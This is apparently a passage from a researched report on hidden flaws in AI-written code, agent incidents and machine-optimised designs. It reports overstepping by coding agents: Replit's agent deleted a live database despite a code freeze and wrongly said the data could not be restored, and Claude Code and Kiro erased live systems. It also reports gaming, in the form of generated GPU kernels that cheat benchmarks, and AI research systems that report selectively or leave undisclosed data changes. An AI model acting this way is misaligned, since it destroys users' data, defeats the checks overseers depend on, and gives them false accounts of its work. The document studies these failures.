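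A different mix of flaws can also make checking easier. If a model repeats one mistake thousands of times, a single new rule can catch most of the cases. Two types of flaw account for 62% of DeepSeek-Coder's Java findings, so a team could search for those two directly. The mix may also change with each new model. The types of ordinary defect in Claude Opus 4.8's code closely resembled those in the human code, but its Python had 26 command injection findings against 8 in the human code, and its C had 18 findings of race conditions (where the result depends on the timing of separate operations) against 9.

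## Failures reported from software in use

Scanners and test suites count flaws that might cause harm. An incident report starts with a failure, or with a flaw found in a running system, and can show how the flaw got past every check. But many reports of "AI failures" aren't about AI-written code. In some, an agent damaged a working system while doing its job, and in others people blamed AI without proof that it played a part.

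### Missing access rules at Moltbook and Lovable

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that attracted wide attention in early 2026. Its founder said AI had written all the code. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how the company's researchers browsed the site like ordinary users and gained full access to its database within minutes. They could read 1.5 million agents' login tokens, tens of thousands of email addresses, and private messages, some of which contained keys for OpenAI's services. They could also edit other people's posts.

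Moltbook stored its data with Supabase, a service that lets a web page query a database directly from the visitor's browser. The page includes a key that anyone can find. This is safe if the database has row-level security, a set of rules for which rows each visitor may read or change. Moltbook's database lacked those rules, so the key gave anyone who found it administrator access. Functional tests would probably not have revealed this, because the site works for ordinary users with or without the rules.

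Moltbook's team made its first repair within two hours of Wiz's first message, but Wiz then found more exposed tables and showed that outsiders could still edit posts. The last repair came after about three hours. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the problem independently. It is unclear whether anyone had already misused it, or why the rules were missing. Wiz traces the problem to a single database setting, which the AI tool may have left out or the founder may have overlooked.

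The same weakness had appeared in many applications built with Lovable, a service that generates websites from typed requests. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes a scan of 1,645 projects from Lovable's public showcase. A script visited each home page, recorded its database requests, and altered them to try to retrieve all the data. It found inadequate access rules in 170 projects (10.3%). The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and secret keys.

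The 10.3% figure may be too low because the script checked only home pages. It could also include some data that the owners meant to be public. Palmer worked for Replit, a competitor of Lovable, but an engineer at Palantir independently found and demonstrated the same flaw.

Lovable added a security scan in April 2025. Palmer reports that it checked only whether an access rule existed, not whether the rule was correct. A month later, Palmer retested a site that a Lovable employee maintained. The site refused improper requests from logged-in users but accepted them when Palmer removed the login information. He could add a record marked as paid without paying.

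NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, the official US record of the vulnerability, marks it as disputed. Lovable objects that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. The company is disputing who should have written the rules, not whether outsiders could read the data.

### A wrong price at Moonwell

In February 2026, a pricing error cost the cryptocurrency lending service Moonwell $1.78 million. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* reports that the error came from a pull request that listed Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author.

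Moonwell's users borrow money against cryptocurrency they deposit. If a deposit becomes worth too little to cover the loan, other people can repay part of the loan and take the deposit at a discount. Moonwell therefore needs a program, called an oracle, to supply current prices. One currency, cbETH, was worth about 1.12 units of another, ether. The oracle should have multiplied 1.12 by the dollar price of ether to get about $2,200, but it left out the multiplication and reported a price of $1.12.

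This error was silent because the program kept running and returned a number in the expected format. Traders and automated programs took 1,096 cbETH, worth about $2.4 million, from borrowers who had done nothing wrong. Moonwell's monitoring detected the false price, but correcting the oracle required a vote and a waiting period lasting five days. Moonwell limited new borrowing in the meantime but couldn't stop others from taking existing deposits.

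Mikko Ohtamaa of the company Trading Strategy pointed out that no test checked whether the price was plausible. Such a test would have caught the error no matter who wrote the code. Moonwell's post-mortem explains the arithmetic, but the link to AI comes from the co-author label, which doesn't show whether Claude or the developer wrote the faulty line. *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* (Web3 Is Going Just Great) reports that the security auditor who first blamed Claude later accepted that senior developers could have made the same mistake.

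### Agents that deleted live systems

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change anything, but the agent deleted the live database. It then told him the data could not be restored, but in posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin reports that the restore worked.

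Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The code freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had permission to change the live database. According to Fortune (2025), Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan.

Why the agent deleted the data is less clear. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent's explanation that it "panicked instead of thinking", but a model can produce a plausible explanation of its own behavior whether or not that explanation is true.

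Fortune (2026) reports that Claude Code erased engineer Alexey Grigorev's live website, including a database with years of course data. A setup mistake on a new laptop meant the automation could not tell the real system from duplicates that were safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon support. He blamed himself for relying too much on the agent and letting it carry out the changes from start to finish.

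These cases are evidence about permissions and supervision rather than the quality of the code that agents write, because the agents could have deleted the databases even if their code had been perfect.

### Amazon's disputed outages

In 2026 the Financial Times reported two sets of failures at Amazon that it linked to AI tools. Amazon disputed both reports.

| Failure | Press account | Amazon's account |
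|---|---|---|
| Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, December 2025 | Amazon's agent Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption | An employee had misconfigured access controls, and the involvement of AI was a coincidence |
| Amazon's shopping site, early 2026 | An internal note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a trend of incidents | One incident involved bad advice from an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |

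The two accounts of the Cost Explorer failure are compatible. PC Gamer's *The engineers let the AI resolve an issue without intervention* quotes Amazon as saying that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Those permissions allowed the deletion, and the Financial Times' sources say that Kiro chose it. Amazon argues that the same thing could happen with any tool or by hand. The permissions could have been too broad in either case, but a person with the same access might have chosen a less drastic repair.

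Futurism's *Internal Saboteur* reports that, according to employees, the engineers did not require a second person's approval, which they normally would have. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests this check had been missing. But even if the press account is entirely right, this was a harmful action by an agent, like the deletion at Replit.

Amazon's shopping-site failures could have involved AI-written code. They included an outage of nearly six hours that Amazon blamed on an erroneous "software code deployment". *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* (Financial Times) quotes an internal note that listed "novel GenAI usage" without established safeguards as a contributing factor but didn't identify particular incidents. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the note described a pattern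 going back to the third quarter of 2025, and that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

Amazon's denial covers only one week's outages, so it doesn't contradict the note's claim about earlier months. The denial also depends on what counts as a cause. Amazon says an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. But it calls the cause "unrelated to AI" because its systems had let a user error spread too far. The failure seems to have required both the bad advice and the weak safeguard.

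Amazon also says it has seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools. The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* notes that the company has released no data that would let outsiders check this claim.

### The November 2026 outages

In mid-November 2026, failures at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) occurred within a week of one another. Many people suspected AI. The organizations reported no sign of an attack, and the US government said the failures weren't connected.

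Microsoft gave the most detailed explanation. Its email service was down for almost 24 hours from November 12, and International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports canceled operations at British hospitals and an outside estimate of $7 billion in losses. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) summarizes the company's account of the cause:

1. In July, Microsoft installed a fix on its gateway servers, which direct traffic to its services. The fix contained a defect that could make a server stop responding under heavy load.
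2. Load tests missed the defect because they used different traffic and mostly ran on machines with fewer processor cores, where the problem was milder.
3. Microsoft introduced the fix gradually over several weeks, and it ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.
4. About 15 hours before the outage, traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, moved to the gateways that also handled email. Nearly 14% of the gateway capacity was out of service for an unrelated reason.
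5. The extra load triggered the defect. As servers failed, their traffic moved to others and overloaded them too.

Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that a separate mechanism for containing failures also didn't work. The defect had gone undetected through load tests, a gradual release and months of normal use.

Microsoft says the outage was not related to AI or agents. Its statement is the best available evidence, though outsiders can't inspect the history of the July fix. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) accepts the denial but still uses the November outages to warn about unreviewed AI code. It describes the failed systems as software that people wrote and reviewed "the old way", but nobody has published evidence for that either. Microsoft's denial rules out AI as the cause but doesn't establish who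 wrote every part of the failed systems, and the other organizations have released much less detail.

A different theory is that AI caused some of the outages indirectly, by finding so many security flaws that engineers rushed the repairs. The pressure is real. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, reports that Microsoft's October update fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, that staff don't always have time to test every update fully. But the evidence varies from one outage to another:

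| Organization | Cause it gave or the press reported | Evidence of hurried patching |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Trouble during scheduled maintenance | The director of national intelligence blamed security patches |
| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug | Unnamed sources and a senator's office blamed patches for bank outages |
| FAA | A router replacement | No specific evidence |
| Microsoft | A latent defect in a July network fix | No specific evidence |

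The evidence is strongest for the NSA. The Los Angeles Times article *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* quotes the director, Jay Clayton, as saying that some systems, including some at the NSA, did "not come back up" after repairs to PHP, a programming language behind many websites. AI had helped find the flaws in PHP. The claim about the banks comes from three unnamed people who told the Washington Sun about private talks, and from a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team. Microsoft's July fix had been running for months, and the company hasn't said what the fix was for.

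If hurried patching did cause some of these outages, those outages resulted from finding flaws faster than people could safely repair them. They would be evidence about AI-written code only if AI had also written the faulty patches, which nobody has established.

### Why cases don't give a failure rate

A failure rate requires a denominator, the number of changes that could have failed. One faulty pull request at Moonwell doesn't show how many others with Claude as co-author worked correctly. Protos mentions that the contributor's profile showed more than 1,000 commits in the preceding week. The Lovable scan has a denominator, but no comparable figure for Supabase sites built without AI. Vulnerability registers have a similar problem because most of their entries can't be traced to either AI or human authors.

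Companies also have little reason to publicize their failures. Outsiders exposed the flaws at Moltbook and Lovable, a customer publicized the deletion at Replit, and the reports about Amazon relied on employees and internal documents. Failures that no customer notices are easier to keep quiet, so the known cases are likely to be unusually harmful or visible. Their average harm would be a poor estimate of *h*, the average harm from a flaw that gets through.

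AI involvement also makes a failure more newsworthy. Suppose AI-written and human-written code each cause 500 failures, and journalists report 20% of the AI failures but 5% of the others. Readers would then see 100 failures from AI-written code and 25 from human-written code. Moonwell had lost $1.7 million and $3.7 million in two earlier pricing failures, but the February loss of $1.78 million became a story about AI because Claude's name was attached to it.

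Registers of AI incidents include only cases that someone has already linked to AI, and some of their entries are wrong. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) reports "permanent data loss", but Lemkin recovered the data. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026) describes the faulty code as AI-generated, but the co-author label doesn't prove that it was. Both entries have AI-generated summaries.

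Some writers attribute a bug to AI because the company uses AI heavily. The Pragmatic Engineer describes a fault on the Claude.ai home page that erased what users had typed, and assumes that AI wrote much of the site because AI writes around 80% of Anthropic's code. That share makes it likely, but not certain, that AI wrote the faulty lines, and it doesn't show that a person would have avoided the mistake.

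Surveys can reach companies whose failures never become news. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, reports a survey in which four in five organizations had experienced outages caused by AI code. But this figure gives an organization with one outage among thousands of changes the same weight as one with an outage every week. If AI writes half of a company's code, it will cause about half of the outages that come from faulty code, even if it is as reliable as the company's programmers.

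## Unplanned features in circuits, GPU programs and research pipelines made by machines

The evidence so far concerns ordinary software, but the claim that AI-designed systems contain more hidden hazards also covers designs that a machine finds by trying many candidates and keeping the best, and research that a machine carries out alone. There is less evidence on these, and the oldest comes from electronic circuits and involves no language model.

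### A circuit that used unconnected parts

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how a computer evolved a circuit that tells two tones apart. The circuit used 100 small logic cells in one corner of a chip that software can rewire, and 1,800 bits specified how the cells were set and connected. It had to output 5 volts for one tone and 0 for the other. An engineer would normally time the waves with a clock or a capacitor, but Thompson allowed neither.

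The computer worked as follows:

1. Generate 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. Load each string onto the real chip, play ten half-second tones, and score the circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones.
3. Copy the best string unchanged. Produce 49 more from parents chosen mostly among the high scorers, with a few random changes.
4. Return to step 2.

After about 4,100 rounds the output looked perfect. To find which cells mattered, Thompson then fixed the output of one cell at a time at a constant value, and left it fixed if the circuit still worked. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered, and some of those had no wired path to the output. Fixing one of them badly damaged performance, although its output was not connected to anything. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbors through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling, but did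 not establish which.

The circuit also depended on its temperature and its position on the chip. It worked across the 10°C range of the original experiment but made errors when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another hundred rounds of evolution at the new position restored perfect performance. The scoring in step 2 could not have revealed either weakness, because every test used the same cells at similar temperatures.

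### How selection keeps a side effect

In an invented example, circuit A scores 60 points through its wiring alone. Circuit B scores 55 through its wiring and another 10 because a neighboring cell happens to disturb it in a useful way. B has the higher total, so it leaves more descendants. Later changes survive if they improve the circuit with the disturbance present, and the design gradually comes to depend on it. No one compares the circuit with a plan, so points gained by accident count as much as any others.

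A feature can also survive without improving the score, since selection removes only features that lower it. A harmful feature that has no effect during the tests is therefore as likely to remain as a harmless one. The shop's default key, "changeme", got through its tests for the same reason.

Human engineers can't calculate every physical interaction in a circuit either, so, as Thompson explains, they divide it into parts and restrict how the parts affect one another. Those restrictions prevent many unexpected interactions, though they also exclude some efficient designs.

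The score may reward the wrong thing. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, from ten transistors. Random circuits almost never oscillate, so Layzell also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was only noise. Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency.

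Unlike Thompson's circuit, which did its job by unexpected means, some circuits scored well without doing theirs, which was to oscillate steadily. They had apparently amplified radio signals from nearby computers, and these signals stayed stable enough during the two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial.

Even some of the real oscillators stopped working when a soldering iron on a nearby bench was unplugged. Replacing the transistors in a typical oscillator with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by as much as 30%. In earlier experiments, circuits had worked only while connected to the oscilloscope measuring them.

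Lehman and colleagues collected similar stories from many researchers in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). In these stories, evolving programs and simulated organisms subverted their designers' intentions or exposed bugs in the experimenters' code. The stories are first-hand, but researchers remembered them because they were surprising, and nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd happened.

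### Sakana's GPU programs

Most AI models run on GPUs, which are processors that do many calculations at once. A kernel is a small program that runs on a GPU, for example to multiply two tables of numbers. Developers usually use the ready-made kernels in PyTorch, a standard software library for AI. Faster kernels save money, and a computer can measure their speed automatically, so they are well suited to automated search.

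In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write kernels. Sakana claimed performance gains of 10-100× (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025). It released the kernels with its technical report, so outsiders could run them. According to TechCrunch's *Sakana walks back claims*, one user measured a threefold slowdown, and Lucas Beyer of OpenAI pointed to a bug in the code.

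The search had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which in a number of cases let a kernel avoid the correctness check. In its statement, Sakana credited a reader, @main_horse, with helping to identify the problem. Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that preliminary results put the real gains closer to 10% to 100%.

*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presented Sakana's revised system and a stricter test that varies the inputs and starting conditions. The team ran the system on KernelBench, a set of 250 kernel-writing tasks that most researchers in this area use. Its average speedup was 3.13 times, but only 1.49 times after they excluded tasks with known loopholes. Some of the fake speedups were between 50 and 120 times.

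In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) later checked the kernels that Sakana had released. For each of 59 KernelBench tasks, they had a language model review the fastest supposedly correct kernel, moving to the next fastest whenever it rejected one. They found acceptable kernels for 52 tasks and an average speedup of 1.13 times. The speedup is based on Sakana's own timings because Hari and colleagues did not run the kernels.

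Their reviewer found a minor issue in 24 of the 52 accepted kernels. This category includes small approximations, but also faults that the tests could not reveal. For example, a kernel may store a copy of a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine the network's behavior, and keep using that copy after the weights change. The kernel passes the benchmark because the weights never change there, but it would silently produce wrong results in a network that is still being trained.

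### What later tests of generated kernels measured

KernelBench's standard test uses random numbers between 0 and 1. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 had exploited this in a kernel for ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. If the input had the same dimensions as the test input, the kernel returned it unchanged. It passed the test and was 374 times as fast as PyTorch. Given an input of the same dimensions that contained negative numbers, it would return wrong results without warning.

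Zhang and colleagues added hidden tests with larger, smaller and negative numbers, and compared the kernels with PyTorch in its faster arithmetic mode. GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. Most of the drop came from the fairer comparison, not from faulty kernels. For example, on tasks that combine several operations, the faster PyTorch mode lowered the speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests lowered it further only to 0.85. Kernels relied on the narrow test inputs in 11.6% of the problems.

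Another loophole arises because rounding can make two correct kernels give slightly different answers, so the test accepts small differences. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) points out that if all the correct answers are smaller than the permitted difference, a kernel that returns only zeros will pass. Two of the generated kernels passed this way, and an automatic check for cheating missed both because it looks for calls to ready-made libraries.

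Kernels can also give wrong answers without exploiting anything. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) classified 683 failures by several models. More than half never compiled, but 257 (37.6%) ran and returned results of the right size with the wrong values. The benchmark caught these errors, but a weaker test might miss them.

Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, planted nine typical mistakes in kernels. A test with one fixed input size missed all nine, while a test with varied sizes caught them all. One of the faulty kernels returns twice the correct answer and should fail almost any comparison, so the fixed-size test may have been unusually lax.

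One of Sarkar's planted mistakes shows why input size matters. The kernel processes a row of numbers in fixed-size blocks and fills the unused places with zeros, which wrongly count toward a total. The answer is right for a row of 256 numbers, which leaves no unused places, but wrong for a row of 3. Because Sarkar planted the mistakes himself, the experiment can't show how often models make them.

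Hari and colleagues also examined their own agents, which revised each kernel many times. In each version of the experiment, GPT-5.2 wrote 104 to 139 kernels that ignored their input and returned a stored answer, or about 5% of attempts if each version made 40 attempts at all 59 tasks. Weaker models rarely did this. Once an agent found a shortcut, its later attempts tended to keep it, much as the evolved circuits kept their side effects. In one version, counting these kernels and others that only called PyTorch would have raised the average speedup from 2.85 to 5.34.

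When the smaller GPT-5-mini was told not to cheat, the number of attempts that the reviewer classed as cheating fell in two versions of the experiment and rose in the other two, in one case from 50 to 95. The reviewer was a language model, so some of its judgments may be wrong.

### Research papers that leave out how the result arose

Some AI systems carry out whole research projects, from idea to finished paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two of them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The systems had to train programs to classify sequences of colored shapes according to a hidden rule. The task was invented for the study so that the systems could not know the answer from their training data.

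Luo and colleagues checked for data leakage, in which a program learns from examples that should be used only to test it. They gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label, so a program that had learned the rule perfectly would score about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the program had seen the test answers.

Neither Agent Laboratory nor The AI Scientist v2 accessed the test answers during training, but some scores were still too high, including three of 100%. In 7 of the 40 runs, a system used only part of the data or made up its own. Both of the affected Agent Laboratory papers and some of those by The AI Scientist v2 failed to disclose this, so a reader would have taken the result for a score on the original data.

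A second experiment tested for selective reporting. Each system uses a language model to choose which of its experiments to pursue or report. Luo and colleagues gave that model five candidates, ranked from best to worst on the training and validation data, which researchers use to develop a program. They then reversed only the candidates' test scores. The share of trials in which The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst candidate rose from 0% to 49%, and the share for Agent Laboratory rose from 1% to 10%.

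Choosing the candidate with the best test score inflates the reported result, because that score partly reflects luck. Suppose five programs are each right 70% of the time and face separate tests of 100 examples. The best of the five scores will average about 75%. With 10,000 examples, the size of Luo and colleagues' test set, it will average only about 70.5%. The inflation is therefore largest when the test is small or the system tries many candidates.

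Luo and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer could detect such faults. They assembled 200 projects for each of four faults, half with the fault, and asked a language model to identify those that had it. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Fault | Correct from the paper alone | Correct from the paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of test data sets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
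| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misleading choice of measure | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The paper alone was almost useless for detecting faults. With logs and code, the model detected 78% of the faults but also raised a false alarm on 30% of the sound projects. If only one project in ten had a particular fault, about 22% of the warnings would be correct. No human reviewers took part, and the researchers inserted some of the faults by hand, including the cases of data leakage. Those faults may be easier or harder to detect than natural ones.

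*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that keeping more records helps but doesn't solve the problem. The researchers built a system that keeps a record linking each claim to its sources, code and experiments. In their audit, between 3.6% and 16.7% of the system's claims didn't match that evidence, depending on the subject and the type of evidence. Three other systems did worse in every comparison, although the researchers were evaluating their own design.

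Auditors may also overlook evidence in the records. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) tested AI auditors on a report that gave an error rate as 34% instead of 43%. Only five of nine auditors noticed, because the correct figure appeared in the output of the analysis code and not in the main table of results. Warnings are hard to interpret too. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) looked at 20 warnings about scientific code that had passed its tests. Some pointed to real departures from the instructions, while others arose from contradictions in the instructions or from weak tests.

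### From these cases to AI-designed systems in general

These cases show that optimization can produce features nobody planned, but not how often. Thompson analyzed one final circuit, and Lehman and colleagues collected memorable stories. The kernel studies do include the totals needed to calculate a rate, but their benchmarks have known loopholes and reward speed above all. Luo and colleagues tested two systems on one artificial task.

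The cases also don't show that unplanned features are usually dangerous. Thompson's circuit did exactly what he wanted but might fail on a cold day, which would matter in a medical device but hardly at all in a laboratory demonstration. The ReLU kernel is more worrying because its errors are silent, but it would do harm only if someone used it outside the benchmark.

Language models also differ from evolutionary search because they learn from code that people wrote. Thompson's computer began with random bits and had no examples of good design. A language model tends to imitate programmers' habits, such as dividing a program into functions with separate jobs, which are the kinds of restriction that Thompson's circuit lacked. The model's code, and many of its mistakes, will therefore usually look familiar.

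Software also has fewer possible sources of hidden side effects than a physical circuit. Thompson could not determine how the unconnected cells affected the output, even with the complete wiring diagram. The trick in the ReLU kernel is a condition in the code that a programmer could read and understand. The difficulty is getting someone to read it, especially when there are thousands of candidate kernels and the fastest one has already passed its tests.

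Imitation doesn't rule out such shortcuts, though. The two kernels that returned only zeros came from ordinary requests, with no search for higher scores. The model may have learned to do this in earlier training, or it may have made a mistake that happened to pass the test.

When a language model's output goes into a search, both processes operate, as they did at Sakana. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of containing a shortcut that beats every legitimate solution. The best of 40 independent attempts will then contain a shortcut 33% of the time. Shortcuts can therefore be rare in single attempts but common in designs that a machine selected from many. The same would be true if people wrote the 40 attempts and a computer chose the winner by the same test, but none of these studies includes that comparison.

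## How many flaws the studies cannot see

Every flaw count in these studies depends on a detector, such as a scanner, a test suite or a human reviewer. The count leaves out any flaw the detector can't recognize, so a low count may mean sound code or a weak detector. Researchers can compare a detector's results with what experts find by reading the same code, and can estimate statistically how many flaws remain undetected.

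Scanners miss flaws outside their lists of patterns, tests miss inputs nobody foresaw, and public registers omit unreported flaws. Even a mathematical proof covers only what someone thought to specify. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and a theorem prover checked against a formal specification. Some defects remained, including one in an encoder that was correct for only one set of parameters.

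### How often scanners are wrong about generated code

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared two popular scanners with human judgment on 1,080 Python programs written by GPT-4o. Each task carried a risk of one type of weakness, and the reviewers looked only for that type. One reviewer read every program, and a second read 108 of them and nearly always agreed with the first. The reviewers judged 39% of the programs vulnerable.

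| Scanner | Share of vulnerable programs it flagged | Share of its warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% |
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% |
| Both scanners agreeing | 30% | 76% |

Together the scanners found 58% of the vulnerable programs (34 + 54 − 30) and missed 42%. Semgrep missed nearly 200 vulnerable programs and wrongly flagged about as many secure ones. These errors nearly cancelled out, so it passed 60% of the programs as secure, close to the reviewers' 61%.

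Both scanners passed a program that was supposed to redirect visitors only to pages on example.com. The program compared the address with a text pattern but never checked which site the address led to, so an attacker could put example.com before an @ sign and their own site after it. GPT-4o also often presented this code as secure, but it found and fixed the flaw when the researchers mentioned redirect risks.

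If a scanner misses the same share of flaws in AI-written and human-written code, the ratio between the two counts is still right. Firouzi and Ghafari had no human-written code, so they could not check whether the shares are the same.

Miss rates also vary widely between sets of programs. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, reviewed a small sample by hand and report results for 42 programs, half of them vulnerable. Of the 21 vulnerable programs, CodeQL caught 2, Bandit 3 and a scanner called Bearer 9. The model that wrote the programs had been specially trained to write more secure code, and that training may have removed mainly the flaws that scanners recognize.

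CodeQL did far better in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026), where it agreed with manual inspection on 37 of 40 programs and found 19 of the 21 vulnerable ones. That study used CodeQL rules that researchers had already corrected for the benchmark. The sample also makes the catch rate look high, because half of the programs in it were ones CodeQL had flagged. CodeQL had passed the other 20, and 2 of those were vulnerable. If CodeQL flagged only 10% of all programs, and the same shares of flagged and passed programs were vulnerable as in the sample, it would catch only about half of the vulnerable ones.

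Many studies check only the warnings that scanning tools produce. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026), for instance, confirmed 82% of CodeQL's warnings and 74% of Semgrep's in a sample of generated projects. Such figures measure how often the warnings are wrong, but not how many flaws the tools missed.

Scanners can also miss nearly every case of one type of flaw. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) checked code by five models with a logic solver, which searches for a value that would trigger a fault. The solver found such a value for 90 programs. Six common tools, including CodeQL and Semgrep, together missed 88 of these. They flagged the other two for using a risky text function, not for the fault the solver had found.

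A typical fault can occur when a C program reserves memory for *n* 4-byte numbers. If *n* is 1,073,741,825 and the computer calculates the size in 32 bits, the result is too large to store and wraps around to 4 bytes. The program then reserves space for only one number, so writing all *n* numbers runs past the end of that space.

The 88 misses are a poor measure of scanners in general because the test included only flaws that the solver-based tool had found, and Blain and Noiseux founded the company behind that tool. The solver also allowed *n* to be any number, though a real program may never receive one so large. Most current computers calculate memory sizes in 64 bits, where this product would fit.

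### Estimating the total from two detectors

Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch some animals, tag and release them, and later catch a second group. If 40% of the second group have tags, the first catch probably included about 40% of the population. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, software researchers adopted the method in 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection.

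Suppose one method finds 40 flaws in a program and another finds 30, with 12 flaws in common. The first method found 12 of the second method's 30 flaws, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the flaws, then its 40 flaws are 40% of the total:

total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

The two methods together know of 58 flaws (40 + 30 − 12), so an estimated 42 remain hidden.

*Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) gives the formula's main assumptions, which are that the two samples are independent and that every member of the population is equally likely to be caught. Flaws rarely meet the second assumption, because some are harder to find than others whatever the method.

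Suppose the program has 100 flaws, 50 easy to find and 50 hard. One method finds 70% of the easy flaws and 10% of the hard ones, for a total of 40. The other finds 50% and 10%, for a total of 30. Even if the methods work independently within each group, they will have about 18 flaws in common, instead of the 12 expected if all flaws were equally easy to find. The formula gives a total of 67. Together the methods find 52 flaws, so the estimate suggests that 15 remain, when the true number is 48.

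Flaws that neither method can detect don't affect the estimate. If the program also had 60 missing permission checks that neither method found, the formula would give the same answer.

The scanner results for GPT-4o's code show how far capture-recapture can undercount vulnerable programs. Of the roughly 421 vulnerable programs, CodeQL found about 143, Semgrep found about 227, and both found about 126. Capture-recapture would put the total at about 258, only about 14 more than the 244 the scanners found together. Human reviewers had identified about 177 that neither scanner found.

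Human inspectors also tend to find the same faults. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* tested several versions of the method on real software inspections and found that the estimates tended to be too low, especially with fewer than four inspectors. *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model* (2006) proposes a version that allows for correlation between inspectors' results. The correction still depends on the strength of that correlation, which is hard to estimate from only two detectors.

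The estimate can also be too high. If the two detectors look for different things, they will have few findings in common even when no flaws are hidden. Mahmud and colleagues ran sanitizers and a model checker on 4,962 C++ programs. The sanitizers flagged 657, the model checker flagged 1,280, and both flagged only 120. The formula gives about 7,000 faulty programs, which is more than the researchers tested.

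False positives also make the estimate too high. In the first example, suppose 10 of the 40 findings and 10 of the 30 were false, and none of these were among the 12 in common. The right estimate would then be 30 × 20 / 12 = 50, not 100. Researchers therefore need to confirm findings before using the formula, as Theori did when it reduced 8,827 detections to 434 flaws.

### Failures too rare for tests to reveal

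A flaw may be easy to recognize once it causes a failure but almost never cause one. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, begin with a simple model. If a program fails on a share *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

This probability falls to 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3, so after *n* runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

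After 3,000 clean runs, the program may still fail as often as once in 1,000 runs. In a service that handles a million requests a day, that would be 1,000 failures a day. A flaw that causes a failure once in a million runs has a 0.3% chance of appearing in those 3,000 runs.

Evidence accumulates faster for software with many users. After three days without a failure, a service with a million requests a day could put the upper bound on its failure rate at one in a million. But the rule works only if someone notices every failure. The shop's account lookup returns an empty list when the database is down, and anyone who counted that as a normal answer would miss the failure.

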